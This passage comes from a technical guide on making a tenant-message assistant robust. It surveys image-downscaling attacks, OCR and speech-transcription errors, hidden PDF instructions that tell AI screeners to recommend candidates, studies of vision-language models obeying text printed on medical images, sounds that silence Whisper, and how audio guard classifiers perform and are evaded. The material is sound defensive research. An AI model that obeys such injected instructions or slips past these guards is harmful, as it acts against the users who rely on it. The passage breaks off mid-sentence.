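Trail of Bits prefers the first remedy, which is to limit the dimensions of uploaded images and not shrink them. That would suit a system whose images all come from one scanner. Ruth's tenants send phone photos, and a strict limit would reject most of them because they are larger than the main model accepts.

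If a system has to transform an image, the firm wants the user to see a preview of the result, including in command-line programs. Ruth's developer can't show her the model provider's resized image unless the provider returns it. But the developer can shrink each photo below the provider's limit, save that copy, show it to Ruth, and send it to the guard classifier and the main model. The provider then has no reason to shrink it again, though it may still add blank pixels at the edges.

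The value of anti-aliased resizing is harder to judge because the advice has changed. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, called the defences "trivial to administer" for anyone who knows about the threat. TU Braunschweig (2020) announced that a method developed by Quiring's team there made attacks impossible, and that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Five years later, Trail of Bits warned developers not to pick the least vulnerable resizing algorithm and rely on it.

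Both views can be right, because they concern different attacks. The 2020 work dealt with attacks that control a few influential pixels, and resizing is simple enough for researchers to analyse that weakness completely. The hidden text in Zhao's pictures doesn't depend on that weakness. It survives averaging, much as a mosaic becomes easier to recognise from across the room. When Zhao's team tried area averaging as a defence, the attack's success rate only fell from 68% to 67%. Compression, smoothing and two other simple treatments did no better. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) describes another attack, which combines the resizing weakness with an adversarial input aimed at the model. The 2023 detection tests did not include it. Ruth's developer should still choose area averaging, which has few drawbacks, but should not claim on that basis that resizing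 cannot introduce text.

Zhao's detector, ScaleGuard, did better. It compares one large version of an image with nine smaller ones and rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the small versions. It reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 of 70 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round to adapt. On a new set of 40 pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 17 (42.5%) to 6 (15.0%).

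These tests used a single, older 7-billion-parameter model and a different scoring method, so their figures are not comparable with the 58.75% from the main experiment. Under a stricter scoring rule, the aware attacker's successes fell only from 7 to 3, numbers too small to be sure of an effect. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test and none of the 40 in the second, but a detector that wrongly rejects 4% of harmless images would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all 70. The study did not report how long the ten versions take.

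A cascade could reduce that computation. *VALD* (2026) describes one for adversarial images, in which a quick first stage passes some images and a more compute-intensive second stage compares several altered versions of each remaining image. The more images the first stage passes, the more attacks it may miss. The comparison also fails when every version leads to the same mistake, because the agreement makes a wrong answer look well supported.

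Trail of Bits puts less weight on these image-level measures than on design that limits what any prompt injection can do, for example by asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

### Detail lost by accident

Most users are more likely to lose detail than to be attacked. On Anthropic's standard tier, a scanned A4 page that Ruth sends as an image ends up at about 112 dots per inch. Scanning at 300 dots per inch doesn't help, because the larger scan is shrunk to the same size. At 112 dots per inch, a line of 6-point print is about 9 pixels high, and most of its lower-case letters are only 4 or 5. A clause about the notice period could become unreadable even if nobody tampered with the letter.

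Besides adding white space, Schild and de Melo enlarged their test images by factors from 1.5 to 6. This adds pixels but no information, so a robust model should answer as before. Ten models kept, on average, between 68% and 89% of their originally correct answers. Pixtral-12B was the most stable and Qwen3-VL-8B the least, although the latter had the highest accuracy of the ten on the original images. A good benchmark score at one image size is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at another.

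Shrinking explains only part of this. The study names two other causes. Changing an image's size moves the boundaries between the patches that become tokens, and a larger number of tokens can spread the model's attention too thinly. The pattern of errors helps separate the causes. If answers are right up to the size at which the service starts shrinking images and wrong from there on, lost detail is the likely cause. If answers switch between right and wrong as the size grows, the patch boundaries are a more likely cause.

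Some errors also disappear when the size or layout changes. Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong at first, but got every version wrong for only 11.4% of them. A model that guesses will sometimes be right if it gets enough tries, so this doesn't mean it knew the answers to the rest. A developer could send the same letter at two sizes and ask Ruth if the answers differ, but should not keep trying sizes until an answer looks right.

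### What a tester should record

For each route an image can take through Ruth's assistant, the test record should include:

- the image's dimensions at every handover, starting in the phone app, with a saved copy of each version
- the resizing method, the library and its version, or "unknown" where the provider does not disclose them
- which copy Ruth, the guard classifier and the main model each receive
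- the smallest print that the main model reads reliably, measured on pages with known text in several sizes
- accuracy on the same ordinary images at several sizes, including sizes just below and just above each limit
- for attack tests, how often the model reported hidden text and how often the assistant acted on it, as separate counts next to a baseline
- what the simulated attacker knew about the defences and how many attempts they had
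- the number of harmless images tested, as well as the number wrongly rejected
- the date of the test and the exact model version

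## Text recognition in images and documents

When Ruth scans a letter from her landlord, text recognition, also called optical character recognition (OCR), extracts the text. Her assistant's input guard classifier checks only this text, while the main model also receives the page image. A recognition error can therefore mislead the classifier completely and the main model in part.

### How a program reads a page

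*GutenOCR* (2026) describes the stages of conventional OCR. The program cleans up the image, draws boxes around regions that contain text, recognizes the characters in each box and puts the results in order.

*OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that later stages cannot recover a region that an earlier one missed. If the program that locates text draws no box around a faint stamp, for example, the stamp's text is lost. A box that is too large can also cause errors. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) describes a page on which one box covered several columns. Three OCR programs tried to read it, and none produced usable output. Tesseract got hardly any words right, EasyOCR made fewer spelling mistakes, and PaddleOCR produced all the right words in the wrong order.

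A text recognition program identifies characters from their shapes and from what it has learned about language. Knowledge of language helps it read the smudged word "kitchen" but not a smudged rent figure, because £1,150 and £1,750 are equally plausible. Li and colleagues report that one recent system read only 55.4% of scrambled text correctly. Its accuracy rose to 72.1% when its developers also trained it to reconstruct the image's pixels.

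Reading order is hardest to restore on pages with columns, nested tables, stamps or margin notes. If a letter lists the old and new rents of four flats, a program can read every number correctly and still assign one to the wrong flat.

Many newer systems transcribe a whole page or region with a vision-language model, which takes in images and generates text. Li and colleagues judge such systems by whether the output contains everything visible on the page and nothing else. When the image is unclear, the model may fill gaps with text typical of such a document, or skip the difficult part. The developers of one system, olmOCR 2, found that a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data, and that the model invented text when given a blank page. Fixing the bug did not change the model's benchmark scores, so the benchmark could not have revealed the problem.

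Text recognition systems vary widely in quality. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that Marker, a system trained specifically on documents, clearly outperformed conventional OCR. It also found that, on one type of document, a pipeline using the general vision-language model MiniCPM-V added more wrong characters than the correct text contained.

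### Why stored text can differ from the page

A PDF exported from a word processor stores character codes, along with the fonts and positions needed to draw them. To extract the text, a program has to translate the codes back into letters. Some fonts lack the table that maps codes to letters, so the program has to guess, even though the page displays correctly. The file also may not store the text in reading order.

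These differences are usually harmless. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested a detector for PDFs whose stored text differs from the visible page. The detector often raised font warnings on academic papers, and the researchers checked 30 of the high-confidence ones by hand and found them all harmless.

The text layer of a scanned letter can also differ from the page. If the scanner's OCR program misread the rent amount in the letter, the main model receives one amount in the image and another in the text.

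People also hide text on purpose. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found hidden instructions to AI systems in CVs, research papers, theses and web pages. Almost all of those in CVs told the system to recommend the candidate. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a program that extracts the stored text passes the instruction to the main model. This is a version mismatch, and it is also a prompt injection if the main model follows the instruction.

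A detector that inspects only a PDF's stored text can miss an instruction in the page image, while one that relies on OCR can miss hidden stored text (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026). For letters that Ruth scans herself, the developer can discard the scanner's text layer and send only page images to the main model. For PDFs that arrive by email, the developer needs to check both the stored text and the page images, unless it also converts these PDFs to page images and discards their stored text.

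### What recognition errors do to later components

Many business systems pass the recognized words and their box positions to a second model, which finds the total on a receipt or answers a question. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen and Le, 2025) measures how errors in this information affect the second model. Nguyen and Le altered the box positions, the page's pixels and the text, separately and together, across four datasets and six model families.

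The table gives the losses for LayoutLMv3, the model they studied most closely. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for randomly moved boxes and the second for boxes moved to do as much damage as possible.

| What was disturbed | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) | Receipts (SROIE) | Questions about documents (DocVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box positions | 7.9 / 13.3 | 1.3 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 5.6 | 0.1 |
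| Text, with a tenth of characters replaced | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Positions, pixels and text | 28.9 / 29.2 | 13.2 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 28.2 | 35.4 |

The first three columns show points lost on the F1 score. The last uses a score that gives partial credit for answers with small spelling differences.

Position matters a lot on a form, where it links a label to its value, but hardly matters for DocVQA's questions. On the SROIE receipts, random position shifts lowered the score by half a point and deliberate ones lowered it by 5.6 points, so a test with random errors would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

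Disturbances designed for LayoutLMv3 also worked on other models. The older LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points on forms when positions, pixels and text were all disturbed, but it lost 40.8 even when the boxes were moved at random. ERNIE-Layout lost at most 7.5 points in the transfer tests. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the risk considerably, even if the OCR program stays the same.

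Nguyen and Le altered the OCR results directly. Someone who writes to Ruth controls only the page, so they would have to make the OCR program produce the damaging errors. The figures measure how sensitive the second model is to such errors, not how often an attack through a letter would succeed. Nguyen and Le also did not test models that read the page image without OCR.

### Direct vision against an OCR pipeline

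In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 16 models that take in the image directly with two pipelines in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracted the text and a language model answered from the text alone. The 812 test questions require both reading and reasoning. 482 of them concern documents, receipts, handwriting, street scenes and similar images, and the other 330 concern charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

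Each system answered the questions with clean images and with images altered in 15 ways: two kinds of blur, warping, a colour shift and simulated snow, each at three strengths. One of the study's robustness measures, worst-case retention, is the accuracy in the worst condition divided by the accuracy on clean images. The worst-case accuracies below are this ratio multiplied by the clean accuracy.

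| System | Documents and scenes: clean → worst | Charts, tables and geometry: clean → worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 60.6% → 53.4% | 49.7% → 37.9% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% → 39.8% | 26.4% → 21.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with thinking, direct | 79.1% → 73.7% | 69.7% → 60.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then Gemini-3-Flash with thinking | 65.2% → 51.9% | 48.8% → 32.4% |

Direct vision outperformed the text-extraction pipelines in every comparison. The gap on charts is unsurprising, since extracted text leaves out the height of a bar or the angle in a diagram. But the pipelines also did worse on documents, where the gap for both language models was wider in the worst condition than on clean images.

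Cheng and colleagues also found that a more capable model is not necessarily more robust. On charts, tables and geometry, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy, 78.2%, but fell to 48.8% in its worst condition. Gemini-3-Flash without thinking started lower, at 71.5%, but fell only to 61.5%. A developer who chose between them by clean accuracy would get the model that performs worse on poor images.

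Retention, the ratio of worst-case to clean accuracy, can also mislead, because it rises when clean accuracy is low. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was asked to reason step by step about charts, tables and geometry, its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594. Its worst-case accuracy still improved, from about 31% to 45%, because its clean accuracy rose from 49.4% to 76.1%. A safety case should report both accuracies as well as the ratio.

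The pipelines used only one OCR program, so a better one might narrow the gap. The disturbances were artificial and not meant to imitate real damage. The researchers mostly applied them one at a time, but in a small trial with GPT-5.1, coarse pixels and snow together lowered the score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. A creased letter photographed in bad light could likewise be harder to read than separate tests of creases and lighting would suggest.

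### Does native vision remove the weak link?

If direct vision is better, the developer could drop text recognition and let the main model read the page itself. That would prevent errors in handing over the text and let the model see which number belongs to which flat. But Ruth's assistant already gives the main model both the image and the text, and Cheng's team compared image alone with text alone, so their results don't show that removing the text would help her.

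Specialized systems are still somewhat better than general-purpose models at exact transcription. On OmniDocBench, a test of converting pages to structured text, Li and colleagues report overall scores from 83.8 to 93.7 for general-purpose models and from 93.3 to 96.9 for specialized and hybrid systems. A model that answers questions about a letter well can still be the worse choice for copying its reference number.

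Newer models also make mistakes on simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

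The 73% is a share of the models' errors, not of all their answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed, which makes it harder than a random sample of easy questions. The fall from single-try accuracy to consistent accuracy matters more for Ruth, whose assistant has to read every letter correctly. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions, including some on reading text, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily.

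Medical researchers have shown that better text recognition does not stop prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) ran 594 attacks on four models, using images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. They either printed instructions to overlook the disease in an image or typed them into the request.

| Model | Cancers missed without instructions | Cancers missed with instructions |
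|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models date from 2024, and 18 cases are few, but a follow-up with newer models had similar results. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on eight tasks using 100 clips of surgical video. Misleading text that stayed on screen throughout reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, from 80% to 50%, and that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. In a smaller test on bleeding, the visual descriptions the models gave before reaching a verdict also became less accurate, so asking a model to explain its reasoning is a doubtful safeguard.

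Native vision reduces one source of error, but the model can still misread text or obey instructions on the page. Native vision also removes the transcript that a separate OCR program would produce, which the developer could store and compare with the page. Without a transcript, a misreading inside the main model may show up only in the answer. The developer would still need OCR for any guard classifier that reads only text.

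### Defences and their limits

One defence is to have two programs read the letter and to ask Ruth when they disagree about an amount, a date or a name. This works only if the programs make different mistakes. Each program should find the text regions itself, because the three OCR programs that received the same oversized box all failed. Two copies of one model are a poor choice because they are also likely to make the same mistakes. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

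Another method is to compare a PDF's stored text with the visible page. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches the stored text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system. It then runs OCR on the part of the page where each passage should appear and reports any words missing from the visible page. This works regardless of how someone hid the text.

Murray tested the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and got three false alarms, or 0.09%. The tool found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents known to contain them. But Murray had collected most of those documents by searching the web for typical phrases, several of which were also on the tool's list, so this result is weak evidence that the tool would catch unusual wording. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, which is acceptable for Ruth's post but slow for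 a live conversation.

OCR programs can also attach a confidence score to each word. If the developer discards the scores, the main model receives a doubtful "1,750" as if it were certain. If the developer passes them on, the assistant can show Ruth that part of the letter and ask her about it. To find that part, the assistant also needs a link from each word to its place on the page, which Li and colleagues say plain text formats generally leave out. The developer should check the scores against known text. About nine in ten of the words scored at about 90% should be right. Even well-calibrated scores offer little protection from an attacker, who may be able to cause an error with a high score.

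Purification methods try to remove an attacker's changes before recognition. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the image to keep its overall structure, such as strokes and loops, and discard small disturbances. The team tested it on single digits, single letters and computer-generated images of words. On the word images, attacks on five OCR models succeeded almost every time without the defence and 44% to 88% of the time with it.

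When attackers took the defence into account, one type of attack succeeded on only 9% of digits, but another succeeded on 81% of digits and 84% of letters. Kumar and colleagues did not test full pages, so their results can't support a claim about Ruth's letters. Purification is also the wrong remedy for an instruction printed in ordinary type, because it would aim to preserve the text.

### A test plan for the scanned letter

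Suppose the developer wants to claim that in fewer than 1 case in 200 the assistant acts on a misread letter without asking Ruth. "Misread" here means a wrong amount, date or name, or a missing "not". The usual measure, the character error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. It is too coarse for this claim, because a 2,000-character letter with one wrong digit scores 0.05% whether the digit is in the rent or in an unused fax number.

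The developer also wants to support the hijacking claim. The plan could look like this:

| What to measure | On which documents | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Letters misread and acted on without a question to Ruth | 600 real letters from Ruth's scanner, in the usual mix of print, faxes and handwriting | Seven or more |
| Numbers attached to the wrong flat or date | 600 letters with columns or rent tables | Seven or more acted on without a question |
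| Invented text | Blank pages and the blank backs of letters | Any action based on it |
| Text that Ruth cannot see | PDFs with harmless mismatches, and others with hidden test instructions | An action against Ruth |
| Obedience to visible text | Letters with printed test instructions | An action against Ruth |

If the true rate were exactly 1 in 200, a test of 600 letters would find no failures only about 5% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence for the first claim. Seven or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time at that rate, so they would be good evidence against the claim. With one to six failures, the developer needs more letters or a weaker claim. To make the claim for handwriting separately, the developer needs 600 handwritten letters.

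Testing on real letters matters because clean or artificial pages can hide errors. In examples from *WeVisDoc* (2026), further training corrected missing tables and wrong reading order but left misread numbers and characters on physically damaged pages. The test set should therefore include creased, stamped and faintly printed letters. Testers should also record how often the assistant asks Ruth unnecessary questions, because she may stop reading its questions if there are too many.

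One successful attack disproves the hijacking claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove that an attack is impossible. The record should state how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the defences, and whether they could adapt after each failure.

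## Speech transcription

When a tenant leaves a voice message, Ruth's assistant transcribes it, and the input guard classifier and the main model both work from the transcript. If the transcriber drops a "not" or adds a sentence, both will treat the altered transcript as what the tenant said.

### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A digital recording is a long list of measurements, often 16,000 for each second. Most recognisers cut it into short slices and calculate how much energy each slice has at different pitches. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the slices into lists of numbers that describe the speech sounds. The last step turns those numbers into text. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared nine recognisers that use three designs for this step:

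- The oldest design maps slices of sound directly to characters, without a language model. Their example is Wav2Vec2-large.
- OpenAI's Whisper has a decoder that writes one token at a time, based on the sound and on the text it has already written. Its training on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings also taught it which words tend to follow which.
- Newer recognisers, such as Qwen3-ASR, pass the encoded sound to a large language model that had already learned from written text.

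Knowledge of language helps a speech recogniser transcribe noisy audio. But when the sound is faint or absent, that knowledge can outweigh the audio and produce a fluent sentence nobody spoke. A decoder has no word for silence, so it has to end the transcript instead. If it does so too early, the rest of the message is missing.

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for the point at which the text stops depending on the audio. In two recognisers, bypassing the last block of the encoder changed the output for nearly every recording, while bypassing a middle block had little effect. However, the new output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was fluent, invented text. Losing the connection to the audio therefore seems necessary for an invented sentence but doesn't fully explain one.

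Recognisers built on large language models can also fail in new ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists translating speech when not wanted, deleting large parts of it, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. The last allows prompt injection before the guard classifier has any text to check. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to transcribe part or all of a recording.

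### Invented passages

In the best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in 2023. They looked for extra text that differed between the two runs and checked it by hand. In 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper had added phrases or sentences that nobody spoke. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the transcript continued with instructions for softened butter in a mixing bowl. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address.

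Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their recordings and 1.2% of the other speakers' recordings. Pauses probably explain part of the gap, since recordings from speakers with aphasia contained no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

When the researchers retested Whisper on the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. Services from five rival companies invented no text on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not reveal recordings on which only a rival would fail.

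Researchers later found the problem in other companies' models too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented passages in transcripts of real business calls produced by seven recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from NVIDIA. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the recordings. The team had deliberately picked recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary calls.

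Whisper is still worth studying because many systems use it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that the large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. Zolkepli tested that version on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. It produced words for 26 of 42 recordings of quiet rooms (61.9%), 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 other sounds. If a lone full stop also counts as an error, it failed on every recording.

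Other published rates for audio without speech vary widely:

- *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which large-v3 wrote something for 40.3% of inputs.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model.
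- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) gives 25% to 29% for three newer recognisers: Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR.

The tests used different sounds, and the rate depends on what counts as an error. A supplier's rate is therefore little use to Ruth's developer without the recordings, the settings and the rule for counting errors.

The invented words can be a safety problem. The most common ones across the seven recognisers in HALAS included "okay", "yes", "ahead" and "thank you". Suppose the assistant asks Ruth aloud whether it should send an email, and a recogniser transcribes background noise as "yes". The assistant would then send an email that Ruth never approved. For sensitive actions, a tap on the screen is safer than a spoken answer.

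### Why a quieter recogniser can be worse

The simplest remedy is to run a voice detector first and transcribe only the parts with speech. Another is to delete phrases that recognisers often hallucinate, using a list like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). In HALAS, each recogniser's ten most common hallucinations made up 55% of its marked hallucinations on average, so a short list could remove many of them. But it would also remove an "okay" that a tenant actually said to agree to a repair date.

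Developers can also train a recogniser on recordings without speech so that it learns to write nothing for them. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained this way. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that were actually in the audio, compared with 69.8% for the original large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of recordings with repeated speech, so a tenant who shouts "help, help, help" could end up with an empty transcript.

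Zolkepli then trained versions of Whisper on audio without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 quiet-room recordings and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On a separate set of real recordings without voices, it still invented text at a rate of 47.8%, down from 99.9%.

Changes inside the model can also help. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy. Aparin's team reduced the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

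Detecting invented words afterwards works less well. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on real speech found 58.5% of the transcripts that contained them, and 46% of its alarms were false. Word error rate can't replace a detector, because some transcripts with invented words had an error rate of only 6.25%.

Whisper's own program has settings that catch some silent passages and unreliable text. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a common program for serving models, lacks several of these settings. A test of the same model in different software may therefore not apply to Ruth's assistant.

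### Error rates by speaker and by noise

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial systems had an average rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Newer systems make fewer errors, but the gap remains. Ginjala and colleagues used recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so vocabulary could not explain the differences. All nine recognisers had their highest error rate for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper large-v3's rates were 10.3% and 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratio alone can mislead here too, because Whisper looks fairer by that measure but Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for both groups.

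A larger model can also be worse for some speakers. On Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, against 13.2% for the smaller medium version, and half of large-v3's errors were added words. Some errors changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

The table shows word error rates on the American recordings under different conditions.

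| Condition | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Strong echo | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| 30% of the recording blanked out | 33.9% | 36.8% |

Gaps in the sound greatly reduce these two recognisers' accuracy, while echo has little effect. A developer should therefore test audio with gaps, such as from a dropped phone connection, before audio with echo, such as from a kitchen. Moderate noise can also affect accuracy more for some speakers than for others. In a different set of recordings, it raised Qwen3-ASR's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell from 4.6% to 3.9%.

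An average error rate for a broad group of speakers can hide large differences within it. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. The average error rate was 11.7% for speakers with the mildest form of aphasia in the data and 30.5% for those with the most severe. Which service does better can also depend on how testers clean up the text before scoring. With little clean-up, Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service on speakers with aphasia, but after the testers removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions, Amazon's did significantly better.

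### Sounds that suppress a transcript

An attacker can also cause missing text. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same short sound, added to different recordings, could make Whisper return an empty transcript for more than 97% of speech samples. The result was specific to the Whisper family, and a sound made for one version was unlikely to work on another. The tests covered eight versions up to medium size, so a developer who uses a larger or newer one should have it tested.

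The consequences depend on the design. In Ruth's assistant, the main model receives only the transcript, so a suppressed request cannot reach it. The harm would be a lost message, perhaps about a gas leak. If the main model received the audio directly while the guard classifier checked only the transcript, the classifier would miss the request, which could still reach the main model.

Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing with several recognisers, which multiplies the computation needed. As with text recognition, this helps only if the recognisers make different mistakes. Zolkepli points out that several newer recognisers, including two from NVIDIA, were trained partly on Whisper's transcripts, and 13 invented words or phrases appeared in the output of all seven HALAS models. A check that needs less computation is to compare the transcript's length with the amount of speech that a voice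 detector finds. If the detector finds 40 seconds of speech but the transcript is empty, the assistant should ask Ruth to listen to the message.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone and background sound, so a reader can miss a threat or a smoke alarm. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) notes that systems tend to capture only one speaker when people talk over each other. If a tenant says "yes, come in on Monday" while a flatmate says "no", the transcript may contain only the tenant's words.

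A guard classifier that reads only text cannot recover any of this. Newer guards, such as GuardReasoner-Omni (Zhu and colleagues) and OmniGuard (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *OMNIGUARD*), take audio as input. The table gives the F1 scores from their developers' tests on harmful inputs.

| Guard | Text, average | Audio, average | MuTox, real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82.0 | 86.0 | 45.4 |
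| OmniGuard-7B | 77.2 | 65.8 | 43.7 |

The audio averages are not comparable, because one covers five test sets and the other two. GuardReasoner-Omni scored above 98 on three of its five sets. Both guards did badly on MuTox, a collection of real speech labelled for toxic language. This could be because real speech is harder to judge than computer-generated speech, or because insults are harder to judge than openly harmful requests.

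OmniGuard's other audio test used a synthetic voice to read out items from a written test set. OmniGuard-7B had a higher F1 score on the spoken items than on the written ones (87.8 against 78.6) but lower accuracy (89.2% against 92.4%). This is possible only if the spoken set had a much larger share of harmful items (at least 39%, against at most 22%). A larger share tends to raise the F1 score, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that the model is better at judging speech.

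Another limitation of synthetic readings is that all the harmful content is in the words. A good transcript would contain it too, so a high score does not show that the guard can interpret tone. The main audio results for both guards compare them only with other models that accept audio, so they do not show whether either guard would beat a good transcriber followed by a good text guard.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both guards alongside general-purpose models. The first two columns of figures show the share of harmful inputs caught, and the last two show false alarms on harmless audio.

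| Model | Harmful text caught | Harmful audio caught | Ordinary spoken questions blocked | Harmless audio with suspicious-looking instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 87% | 99% | 37% | 47% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 3% | 15% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% | 89% | 2% | 7% |

GuardReasoner-Omni caught the largest share of harmful audio, but it also blocked more than a third of ordinary questions. If Ruth receives 20 harmless messages a day and the models block them at the same rates, GuardReasoner-Omni would stop about seven a day and OmniGuard about three a week. However, OmniGuard caught only 60% of recordings that attackers had altered to avoid detection, compared with 81% for GuardReasoner-Omni.

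Wang and colleagues also replaced harmful recordings with silence of the same length. All four models in the table judged nearly all of these clips safe, but MultiGuard, another guard in the study, judged 84% of them unsafe. Its 97% detection rate on harmful audio is therefore weak evidence that it understood the recordings.

### Screening the transcript, the sound or both

| | Transcript only | Sound only | Both |
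|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low if the system already transcribes | Higher, since the guard has to process audio | Highest |
| Delay | The check waits for the transcript | The check can start alongside transcription | The slower of the two checks, if they run side by side |
| Coverage | Recognised words | Words and, in principle, tone and background | Can catch some failures of either check |
| Human audit | Quick to read and search, but may repeat the transcriber's error | Someone has to listen | Disagreements show which recordings to replay |

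The choice of guard should start from what the main model receives. In Ruth's assistant, that is the transcript, so a text guard checks the same words that could hijack the main model. Adding more text guards would not help with a transcription error, because they would all check the same transcript. If the developer switches to a main model that takes audio input, checking the transcript alone will no longer be enough.

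An audio guard would mainly help Ruth with threats and emergencies. It might also detect a harmful request that the transcriber had changed or dropped. If the assistant blocks a message whenever either guard flags it, it will miss fewer harmful messages but block more harmless ones. For a tenant's message, it could instead deliver the recording to Ruth with a warning and not act on it.

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni write an explanation of each decision, which gives a human reviewer something to check. The OmniGuard paper acknowledges that this adds delay and computation. An explanation may also sound convincing when the guard has misinterpreted the audio, so the reviewer still needs the recording. The developer should store the recording with the transcript and the decision, for a limited time because voices are personal data.

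### A test plan for the voice message

If a tenant says "The boiler is not safe to use", the transcripts "Boiler is not safe to use" and "The boiler is safe to use" each omit one of the seven words. Both have a word error rate of 14%, but only the second reverses the meaning and could get someone hurt.

The developer therefore needs a separate measure of lost safety-relevant content. For Ruth, that includes the word "not", amounts, dates, names, addresses, dangers, and requests for the assistant to do something. The test could run as follows:

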